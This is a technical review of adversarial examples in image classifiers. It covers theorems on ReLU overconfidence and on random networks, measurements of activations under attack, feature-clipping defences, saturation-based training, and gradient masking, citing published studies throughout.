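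Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't solve the problem for ReLU networks, because the input only has to move further to reach the same confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a remedy that keeps the ReLUs and adds an extra class, which dominates the original classes far from the data.

### Why the theorem says little about small perturbations

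The theorem requires inputs on the ray that are far outside the pixel range. An attacker who alters an image can't reach them, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. This range also limits every activation in the network once training has fixed the weights. For example, a first-layer neuron with 784 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and no bias can't exceed 39.2.

Hein and colleagues note this restriction. To test how far an input has to go, they scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9 per cent confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. The networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of them, so unjustified confidence also occurs among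 valid images.

Within that range, though, the training method strongly affects confidence. Hein and colleagues trained the same ReLU architectures to give low-confidence predictions on noise images, including noise that PGD had altered to raise confidence. When they repeated the test, the share of valid noise images with confidence above 95 per cent fell to zero on MNIST, 3.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 50.2 per cent on SVHN, while test error barely changed.

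The new training also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, although it had used none made from real images. On CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD with ε = 0.1, average confidence fell from 100 to 63 per cent. This shows that ReLU networks needn't be fully confident on attacked images. The attacks may still have succeeded as often as before, since average confidence doesn't measure robust accuracy.

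### Small perturbations in random networks

Other theorems deal directly with small perturbations, but most of them concern networks with random weights. The simplest case is a linear score w·x. If x has n entries of typical size 1, its Euclidean norm is √n. If the weights are random with variance 1/n, the score and its slope ‖w‖ are both typically about 1, so moving the input by a distance of about 1 is enough to reverse the sign of the score and change the predicted class. Relative to the input's norm, this perturbation is about 1/√n, or 3.6 per cent for an MNIST digit and 0.26 per cent for an ImageNet photograph. This is the Euclidean counterpart of the εmn argument.

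*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that random ReLU networks have the same weakness, up to logarithmic factors, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. It shows that few of the clearly active neurons switch off near a typical input. The rest keep the gradient from becoming too small, so an attacker who follows it in tiny steps soon reverses the output's sign.

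In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for narrowing in networks with one hidden layer, for both ReLU and smooth units. The hidden layer can be very wide, as long as its width grows more slowly than exponentially with n. For ReLU, they also point out that one direction would work for every input, namely the sum of the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight.

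Bartlett and colleagues proved their near-linearity result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, and also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. If depth grows fast enough with n, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, so no small perturbation changes its answer. Such a network still has unbounded units, so unbounded units alone don't make a network vulnerable.

Montanari and Wu (2022) proved the most general of these results in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their theorem covers any non-constant, continuous activation function whose slope exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial, including tanh, the sigmoid and capped ReLU. The depth is fixed, and the layers can have any widths that grow with n. As n grows, the probability that a suitable step along the gradient reverses the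 output's sign tends to 1, while the size of the step relative to the input tends to 0. The proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs showed near-linearity in every direction around the input.

Their formulas also make it possible to compare activation functions. Let g be a standard normal variable, which describes the pre-activations in the first layer. In a wide network with one hidden layer, the score has variance E[f(g)²] and the squared length of its gradient is close to E[f′(g)²], where E means the average over g. The typical distance to a change of sign is therefore

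√( E[f(g)²] / E[f′(g)²] )

This gives the following values for inputs of norm √n.

| Activation function | Average squared output | Average squared slope | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ReLU capped at 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ReLU capped at 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Tanh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Sigmoid | 0.29 | 0.045 | 2.56 |
| Sigmoid minus ½ | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.98 |

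Capping ReLU at 6 makes no difference because the pre-activations almost never get that high. Capping it at 1 makes the network slightly easier to attack because it reduces the score more than the slope. The sigmoid seems much harder to attack, mostly because it outputs ½ at z = 0. This adds the same random constant to every input's score and pushes most inputs into one class. Without that constant, the sigmoid is about as easy to attack as ReLU, even though its slope never exceeds 0.25.

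Saturation doesn't help here either. Making the first-layer weights of the tanh network ten times larger saturates most of its neurons, but the typical distance falls from 0.92 to about 0.42 because the few neurons still near zero respond ten times as steeply.

The scale of the input can matter, however. Montanari and Wu give the example of max(0, z − 1), which is flat up to z = 1. If the inputs are so small that every pre-activation stays well below 1, a small perturbation does not change the output. For ReLU without biases, scale does not matter, because doubling the input doubles the output.

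Recent work extends these results to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers odd activation functions such as tanh and arctan. If the first layer is random and convolutional, the later layers can have any width and depth. The paper also has a theorem for ReLU, but only for networks of constant depth. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that most inputs have adversarial perturbations with a relative size of about one over the square root of the input's size. The proof requires an activation function with a continuous second derivative, so the ReLU version remains a conjecture. For random convolutional networks, the theorems for smooth and bounded units are in some respects stronger than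 those for ReLU.

Other theorems hold for any network. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions and a classifier puts a substantial fraction of them in each of two classes, then most inputs lie close to the boundary between the classes. Montanari and Wu point out that this explains why adversarial examples exist, but not why a single gradient step finds them. Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and people can classify them without being fooled by such small changes. Daniely and Schacham therefore consider the cases where a robust classifier exists more interesting.

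All the random-network theorems describe a network before training, and training changes the weights in non-random ways. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks. They scaled MNIST digits to a norm of 28 and trained ReLU networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd digits from even ones. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. That is consistent with the theory, but they did not test networks with bounded activations for comparison.

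### Training that misses a robust solution

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another and have norm √n. They proved that a sufficiently wide network can classify every example so robustly that an attacker needs a perturbation of size proportional to √n. Ordinary training, however, produces a network that a much smaller perturbation can fool.

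Their simplest case has n examples, each with a single non-zero entry, √n, in its own position. Half of the examples belong to the positive class and half to the negative class. Two networks classify them all correctly, and both have one hidden neuron per example. Neuron j has an output weight of +1 or −1, to match the class of example xⱼ, and the networks differ in their other weights:

- Robust network: incoming weights 2xⱼ/n, bias −1
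- Fragile network: incoming weights xⱼ/n, bias 0

In both networks, example xⱼ gives neuron j an output of 1 and every other neuron an output of 0. In the robust network, the other neurons have a pre-activation of −1, well inside the flat part of ReLU. An attacker has to move the input by at least √n/2 (14 when n = 784) to change the answer. In the fragile network, the other neurons have a pre-activation of exactly 0, so even a tiny change to the input in the right direction makes their outputs positive.

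Suppose the attacker starts from a positive example and adds 4/n times the sum of all the negative examples. With n = 784, each of the 392 negative neurons outputs about 0.005, and together they lower the score from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a norm of only 2.83, whatever n is.

No neuron in this attack outputs more than 1, so capping the units at 6 would change nothing. The fragile network fails because many small responses add up, and the robust one withstands the attack because ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs.

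Training prefers the fragile network because its weights are smaller. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives a standard classification loss low enough, the direction of the weights approaches a solution of the conditions for an optimum of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · score(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, and yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the class. Vardi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every network that satisfies these conditions is fragile, no matter how wide it is. If each class has a fixed share of the m examples, a perturbation of size about √(n/m) is enough to change the predicted class, and the same perturbation works for every example, apart from its sign.

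The proof requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, or a similar limit on the number of examples with the smallest margin. In experiments on random points with random labels, Vardi and colleagues far exceeded this limit, using up to n^1.5 examples in n dimensions, for n up to 1,000. A single small perturbation still changed the network's answer for every example at or near the smallest margin. These examples made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

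That theorem concerns training examples, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar one for new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The trained network classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of size about √(n/k) changes its answer. There is a more robust network of the same kind, whose answer changes only if the perturbation is larger than √n/8. Around a given input, the robust network responds only to movement towards or away from that input's own cluster, whereas the trained network responds to all k directions at once.

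In this setting, the fragility comes from the particular solution that training reaches, and neither the data nor the architecture makes adversarial examples inevitable. This fits the finding that adversarial training can make a network more robust without changing its units, although neither theorem covers adversarial training.

Both theorems assume one hidden layer, well-separated data and training that continues until the loss is almost zero. Their proofs also require that doubling every weight and bias multiplies the output by four, which is true of these ReLU networks but not of networks with tanh or capped ReLU. The proofs therefore don't apply to those activations, and it remains open whether ordinary training with bounded units would find the robust solution.

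## Measurements of activations when a network is under attack

Most theorems about small perturbations concern random networks or idealised data. In a trained network, researchers can directly compare the activations for an image and its adversarial version. If attacks succeed because ReLU has no upper limit, some units should reach values that ordinary images never produce. The εmn argument implies less extreme activations, because small changes in many units can add up.

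The measurements fit the milder prediction for attacks that change every pixel slightly. But activations become extreme when an attacker pastes a conspicuous patch into the image, or when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

### Higher averages under small perturbations

A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter form a map called a channel. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied the channels of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-18 and the older VGG16. In the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, they averaged each of the 512 channels over all positions. They then compared the averages for test images with those for the same images after 20 steps of PGD.

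In networks trained normally, adversarial images generally produced higher average activations than clean images. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, mainly by lowering the activations from adversarial images. Bai and colleagues argue that the higher channel activations make distortion accumulate from the input to the output, but these measurements cover only one layer.

Average activations were higher under attack but still small. Bai and colleagues plot them on a scale from 0 to 1, far below a typical cap of 6. A single position can still have a high value when the average is low. For example, in a 4-by-4 map, one value of 8 and fifteen zeros average 0.5. The plots neither rule out such high values nor provide evidence of them.

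ReLU's lower limit of zero may account for part of the rise in average activation. Suppose two units have pre-activations of 0, and a perturbation raises one by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. Their average pre-activation stays at 0, but their outputs become 0.2 and 0, so their average activation rises to 0.1. A capped ReLU would behave the same way.

The attack also changed which channels responded. For images of a single class, Bai and colleagues counted how often each channel's activation exceeded 1 per cent of the largest. Ordinary images activated some channels often and others rarely. Adversarial images activated the channels more evenly, activating the rarely used ones more often and the frequently used ones less often. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ResNet-152 on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs. After adversarial training, the activation frequencies for ordinary and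 adversarial images were closer, but some rarely used channels still responded to adversarial images.

### Channels that count against the correct class

In ResNet-18, each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 channel averages plus a bias, so the sign of a channel's weight shows whether the channel raises or lowers that class's logit. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted the channels by these weights. In an ordinarily trained network, unaltered images mostly activated channels that raise the correct class's logit, whereas PGD images tended to amplify those that lower it.

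A successful attack must cause some shift of this kind, because the logits depend only on these channels and the attack has to lower the correct logit relative to another one. The measurements also show how widely the shift is spread. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 tested on aeroplanes, about 200 channels that count against the class had average activations above 0.1. If an attack raised 150 such channels by 0.1 each, and each had a weight of −0.1, the correct logit would fall by 1.5 even though no channel had moved far. This is the earlier εmn calculation applied to a hidden layer.

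Adversarial training helped some classes more than others. Under PGD, the network still classified 69.0 per cent of automobiles correctly but only 16.7 per cent of cats. For automobiles, the most active channels were usually those with the largest weights for that class, but this was not the case for cats.

Attacks also lower some activations, which an upper limit can't prevent. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines a ResNet-152 under attack using network dissection, a method that matches individual units to recognisable concepts. When an attack changed the answer from "table lamp" to "studio couch", units for lamps in the deepest layer responded less and units for sofas responded more. Changes in the early layers were harder to detect.

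Xu and colleagues also measured both effects from the input side. They divided adversarial ImageNet images into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how far the correct logit recovered and how far the logit of the attacker's chosen class fell. Some squares mainly suppressed the correct class, some mainly promoted the wrong one, and others did both. In one example, they allowed the attack to change only the region that mattered most for the correct class, and the largest perturbation in any square, measured in the Euclidean norm, rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Suppressing the evidence for the correct class evidently required a larger perturbation when the attacker couldn't also add evidence for the wrong class elsewhere.

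### Lower extremes in an earlier study

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found that adversarial images can produce less extreme values than ordinary images in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, before ReLU. They made 4,000 adversarial images from ImageNet photographs, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for a small change to each photograph that led to a chosen wrong class.

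Li and Li analysed this layer with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the values vary along them across a set of images. Along the first 500 to 700 directions, which carry most of the information about the class, adversarial images had lower extremes and less spread than ordinary ones. The reverse was true along the last 1,000 to 1,500 directions, where ordinary images hardly vary, and some adversarial images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

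A shift of 10 standard deviations along one direction in activation space is extreme only relative to ordinary variation in that direction. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the shift is just 0.1, spread over thousands of units, so a cap on each unit would be unlikely to affect it.

The class scores (logits) were lower too. Ordinary images had an average of about one class with a logit above 20, compared with 0.01 for adversarial images. Softmax still often gave the wrong class a probability above 90 per cent. It depends only on the gaps between logits, so an attack can lower every logit and still produce a very confident mistake. With two classes, logits of 25 and 22 give a confidence of 95 per cent, while logits of 12 and 6 give 99.75 per cent.

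Li and Li found lower maximum values for adversarial images even in the first layer of AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky and colleagues used to make ReLU standard. They suggest that the attack weakens strong signals from the original image. They also blurred adversarial images by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. The share of images with the correct class among the five best guesses rose from almost zero to 73.0 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for the originals. The attack did not account for the blur, so the result doesn't show that blurring is a reliable defence.

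The large deviations in the low-variance directions were the most visible trace of the attack, and a detector based on them separated adversarial from ordinary images with more than 99 per cent accuracy. But Li and Li realised that an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the deviations and still fool the network, because those directions contribute almost nothing to the classification.

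### Reconciling the measurements

An attack can raise the average activation while lowering the maximum. Suppose an ordinary image gives one of ten channels an activation of 5 and the rest 0, while its adversarial version gives all ten an activation of 0.8. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the maximum falls from 5 to 0.8. Bai and colleagues found that adversarial images activate channels more evenly, which would shift the average and maximum in these directions.

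The attacks also had different objectives. The L-BFGS attack balances the size of the perturbation against the loss, so a larger perturbation brings little benefit once the wrong class has clearly won. PGD is designed to raise the loss as far as its budget and number of steps allow. It can push an input far past an ordinarily trained network's class boundary, which could produce larger activations.

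The choice of layer also matters. Li and Li measured values before ReLU, where upward and downward shifts can cancel in an average. Bai and colleagues measured values after ReLU, where a unit that is off can't fall further. The VGG-16 layer also has two more layers of weights above it, while Bai and colleagues' channels feed directly into the logits.

These differences could explain the disagreement, but neither study tested both attacks on the same network, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes. The dataset may matter too. Bai and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that adversarial images activate channels more evenly, but they did not report average magnitudes for that dataset.

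### Suppressing the extra activation

Bai and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by suppressing the channels that adversarial images activate unnecessarily. They added a small classifier that predicts the class from the channel averages, and multiplied each channel by its weight in that classifier, using the weights for the true class during training and for the predicted class during testing.

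Combined with adversarial training, this raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD from 46.5 to 48.9 per cent. With the extra classifier but no reweighting, accuracy was only 44.2 per cent, so the gain appeared to come from the suppression. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, accuracy at the end of training rose from 41.9 to 44.7 per cent.

Yan and colleagues then repeated the test with an attacker who could choose how strongly to target the added classifier. They tried seven settings and kept the most damaging one. Under 100-step PGD, the network with channel suppression had a robust accuracy of 43.2 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for ordinary adversarial training.

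The paper's method, CIFS, reached 48.7 per cent in the same test. It estimates how much each channel matters to the two most likely classes and strengthens or weakens it accordingly. Using two classes helps because, when the model's top prediction is wrong, the correct class is often ranked second. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 51.2 per cent with two classes and 47.2 per cent with one.

The gain from CIFS suggests that it matters which channels respond. It provides little evidence about how high activations should be allowed to go, because CIFS sets no fixed limit on them and requires training the network with extra parts. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have only an intuitive explanation for why adjusting the channels improves robustness.

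### Large feature vectors under adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small area of the image, often about 5 per cent of it, where the attacker can choose any pixel values. A universal patch has to work on many images and in any position. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that these patches produce unusually large activations at the corresponding positions inside the network.

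Many image classifiers average activation vectors across the image before computing the logits. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, for example, normally has 7 by 7 positions, each with a vector of channel activations, so the network averages 49 vectors. An adversarial patch mainly affects the vectors near it, so those few vectors must outweigh all the others to change the prediction.

Yu and colleagues derived an approximate condition for a successful attack. If the changes point in the most harmful direction, the attacker needs

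√2 × (sum of the norms of the changes) > sum of the norms of the original vectors

If a patch changed only one of the 49 vectors, the norm of that change would have to be about 35 times the average norm of the original vectors. In practice, the effect spreads to neighbouring positions. Accounting for the measured spread, Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average norm, and this held for 99.2 per cent of the images they tested.

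By the same condition, an attacker who can change all 49 vectors equally needs to change each by only about 0.7 times the average norm. This helps explain why a perturbation spread over the whole image can succeed without creating such large local activations.

The effect of a patch also grew with depth. In ResNet-50, the change at the patch relative to the average norm was 1.05 in an early block of layers, then 1.80 and 2.98 in later blocks, and 3.39 in the last.

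Yu and colleagues used this finding to build a defence. After each block of layers, they shorten any vector whose norm exceeds α times the average norm in that layer, without changing its direction. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under the LaVAN attack, with α = 1.1.

| Network | Clean images, no clipping | Clean images, clipping | Patched images, no clipping | Patched images, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
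| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.3% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.8% | 48.9% |

The attacker in these tests knew about the clipping and optimised the patch against the clipped network. This makes the results much stronger than those of a test where the attacker doesn't know about the defence. However, the attacks relied on gradients, and a clipped vector passes back almost no gradient for changes in its own length. An attack that doesn't use gradients would therefore be a useful further check.

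The defence is weaker when the patch is less concentrated or is made for a single image. With α = 1.0, ResNet-50's accuracy was 58.3 per cent against square universal patches, 55.4 per cent against patches four times as wide as high, and 50.6 per cent against single-image patches.

This kind of clipping differs from a capped ReLU because its limit depends on the average norm. Rescaling the weights can undo a fixed cap, but making every vector ten times smaller would also make this limit ten times smaller. With α = 1.0, the clipping shortens every vector that is longer than average, including those from ordinary images, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy on clean images.

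High activations can also reveal backdoors. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a network during training so that a small trigger in the image produces the attacker's chosen answer. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adding the trigger strongly activated some of the 128 neurons in the final convolutional layer of a backdoored network.

### Sharp activations on unfamiliar inputs

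Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) studied a more practical version of the problem, in which a classifier receives photographs of things that belong to none of its classes. They compared the activations that ImageNet photographs and nature photographs from iNaturalist produced in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average activation was nearly the same in every unit for the ImageNet photographs, but it varied much more across units for the iNaturalist photographs, with sharp positive peaks in some of them.

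Sun and colleagues clipped the activations in this layer at a fixed value, without retraining the network. They set the value at a percentile of the activations on familiar images and used the logits to decide whether an image was familiar. The false positive rate in the table is the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images.

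| Clipping percentile | Clipping value | False positive rate | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 67.14% |

Clipping only the top 1 per cent of activations improved detection considerably without reducing accuracy. Clipping the top 10 per cent worked best, but a much lower limit also removed information about familiar images and made detection worse than with no clipping.

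The clipping values also suggest that a conventional cap of 6 might have little effect in this layer. On familiar images, 99 per cent of the layer's activations were below 2.25, so the cap would change fewer than 1 per cent of them. Its effect on the peaks from unfamiliar images depends on how many of them exceed 6.

Sun and colleagues traced many of the peaks to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the mean and standard deviation of its values on the training data. If the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.1 and an unfamiliar image produces a value of 2, the rescaled value is 10, even though 2 is not especially large. The peaks disappeared when Sun and colleagues recomputed the mean and standard deviation on a batch of unfamiliar images. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations on unfamiliar images, and clipping helped them too,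 so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

Clipping worked best in the penultimate layer, because familiar and unfamiliar images produce more similar activations in earlier layers. The unfamiliar images were ordinary photographs, not optimised to evade the clipping, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

### Large activations that result from training

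Large activations can also result from training. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, the activations in networks with unbounded units grew, which made the perturbations relatively small. A perturbation of 0.1 is 10 per cent of an activation of 1 but only 0.1 per cent of an activation of 100. An earlier paper by Szegedy and others had found perturbing hidden layers more useful than perturbing the input, but it used a sigmoid network, whose activations can't grow in this way.

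Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this problem without bounding the units. They rotated the vector of hidden activations by a small angle instead of adding a perturbation of fixed size. The resulting change is proportional to the vector's length, so larger activations provide no protection. They trained maxout networks this way, but it helped much less than perturbing the input.

The size of an activation is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the layer, because training can make high values normal throughout a layer. An adversarial patch produces vectors that are large compared with others in the same image, and an unfamiliar photograph produces values that are large compared with those on the training data.

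### Correlation and cause

"Extreme" describes activations well under universal patches and on many unfamiliar images, but not the channel averages that Bai and colleagues and Yan and colleagues measured under small perturbations. In Li and Li's measurements, it applies only relative to the small normal variation along certain directions.

Comparing activations on ordinary and adversarial images can't show which changes cause the error. An attack alters activations throughout the network, and some of the changes may be irrelevant, as the deviations in Li and Li's low-variance directions were. Yu and colleagues came closest to a causal test in their patch experiments, where they limited the large vectors directly and accuracy rose even when the attacker adapted. But their clipping also altered many ordinary vectors, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of extreme values.

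## Experiments that push neurons into saturation, and the attacks that followed

To test directly whether weaker responses make a network more robust, researchers can train one whose neurons respond less and then attack it. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to keep their neurons saturated, and FGSM almost never fooled them. A reply the same year suggested that the attack had failed for a numerical reason. In that reply, a corrected attack reduced the accuracy of similar networks to below 10 per cent.

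### Networks trained to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli took the idea of pushing neurons into saturation from biology. The branches of a nerve cell can add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly before switch-like responses take over. An artificial neuron that takes an MNIST digit as input adds up 784, and the εmn argument depends on sums this large.

To imitate the switch-like behaviour, they added a penalty to the training loss:

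λ × (the sum of φ(z) over all neurons in all layers)

Here φ(z) is the distance from a neuron's pre-activation z to the nearest point where its activation function is flat, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ReLU is flat below zero, so φ(z) = max(0, z), which is ReLU itself. A neuron at z = 3 adds 3λ to the loss, while one at z = −3 adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes ReLUs to switch off, since they have no flat region for positive z.

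The sigmoid is never exactly flat, so Nayebi and Ganguli used its slope as the penalty instead. The slope is largest at z = 0, so the penalty pushes neurons towards either end of the curve. A network can reduce the penalty by enlarging its weights, which makes each neuron steeper near z = 0 and flatter everywhere else. The saturated networks did end up with more extreme weights than ordinary networks.

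A strong penalty at the start would saturate the neurons before they had learned anything, and the vanishing gradient would then keep them from learning. Nayebi and Ganguli found it essential to raise λ gradually from zero, in steps of 0.001 up to 1.74 for the sigmoid network.

The table gives their results on MNIST with ε = 0.25. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on unaltered digits and the second is accuracy under FGSM. The adversarial training also used FGSM.

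| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, fully connected | 97.6% / 0% | 92.27% / 81.71% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
| ReLU, fully connected | 98.1% / 0.41% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| ReLU, convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.32% / 83.83% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

The saturated networks did better under FGSM than the adversarially trained ones, although their training included no adversarial examples. They also seemed to resist stronger attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong class and could change the input by any amount. Adam, a standard optimiser, usually fooled an ordinary network in fewer than ten steps. It failed against a saturated network for some pairs of classes, such as turning a 3 into a 7, even after 30 million steps. L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed in most cases within 1,000 iterations.

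To find out why, Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and recorded how quickly the output changed. An ordinary network's output changed smoothly, while a saturated network's stayed constant over long stretches and then switched abruptly. They thought these flat stretches probably made the network robust, because an attacker who follows gradients would have trouble crossing them.

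But one of those lines ran from a 3 to a 7, and the saturated network confidently classified the image at the end as a 7. Such images therefore existed, yet an optimiser that could change the 3 without limit had failed to reach one. That was a failure of the optimiser, and we can infer little from it about how far the 3 was from the class boundary.

Another part of the analysis doesn't depend on gradients. The saturated networks had a few very large weights and many near zero. In a linear classifier, concentrating the weights like this lowers their total absolute size for a given Euclidean norm, and that total is the mn in the εmn formula. In simulations with 20,000 inputs, the perturbation an attacker needed, relative to the typical size of the input, was almost 40 per cent larger when the weights were more concentrated. But the simulated input was the classifier's own weight vector, so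 the result doesn't show how much robustness would improve on real digits.

### Attacks that changed nothing

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own fully connected networks with the saturation penalty. At first they got the same result as Nayebi and Ganguli.

| Network | Unaltered digits | FGSM | FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
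|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

They then looked at the input gradients of the saturated sigmoid network. More than 98 per cent of the entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 per cent of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged. Most of the 96.6 per cent was therefore accuracy on the original digits.

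Rounding can produce such zeros. At z = 20, the sigmoid's output is about two billionths below 1. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural-network software rounds this to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The true slope is tiny but positive, which would be enough for FGSM because it uses only the gradient's sign.

Brendel and Bethge avoided this problem by computing the gradient on a copy of the network in which they multiplied every sigmoid's pre-activation by a factor below 1, called the gain. With a gain of 0.1, a neuron at z = 20 behaves like one at z = 2, where the slope is large enough to compute. They used this gradient to alter the digits, then fed the altered digits to the original network. FGSM worked well with gains below 0.001. At higher gains, more of the gradients were zero and the attack succeeded less often.

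The ReLU network's apparent robustness came largely from saturation in its softmax, not in its hidden neurons. The slope of the usual classification loss with respect to a logit is p − y, where p is the probability of that class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the logits are so far apart that the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, all these slopes are zero, and backpropagation passes only zeros to the layers below. Brendel and Bethge restored the gradient by scaling the logits down, which did not change which class had the highest score.

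Against the corrected attack, the saturated sigmoid network was no more robust than the ordinary one. The saturated ReLU network kept 8.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.2 per cent for the ordinary one. The difference may be a small real gain in robustness, or the corrected gradient may still have been imperfect.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they couldn't rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli. They also didn't test a convolutional network, the type with the best original result. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical effect. Unlimited attacks failed on the original networks, which makes a numerical effect more likely there too.

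### Gradient masking and its warning signs

The saturated networks are an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead an attacker to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some of the seven contained steps with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient differed from run to run, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

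They listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- An attacker without access to the network's weights does better than one with full access, who could always ignore the extra information.
- An attack with no limit on the change doesn't succeed on every image, although it could replace the image with one from another class.
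- Random sampling finds adversarial examples within the budget when gradient attacks don't.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

The 30 million steps that failed to turn a 3 into a 7 are an instance of the third sign.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, was a direct response to the linear explanation of adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column in a thermometer, to stop the network from responding linearly. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But adversarial images made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67 per cent, which is the second warning sign. To attack the defence, Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's answer but replaced its steps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient.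 Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent they measured for adversarial training alone.

Gradient masking can also arise in networks that nobody has tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task was so easy that the softmax confidence was often rounded to exactly 1. In one test on a ResNet-20, a standard convolutional network, the gradient at PGD's first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles. A linear classifier had no zero gradients at that step on the same kind of images. Mahmood and colleagues overcame the problem with a loss based on the difference between the logits, which doesn't flatten out when the network is confident.

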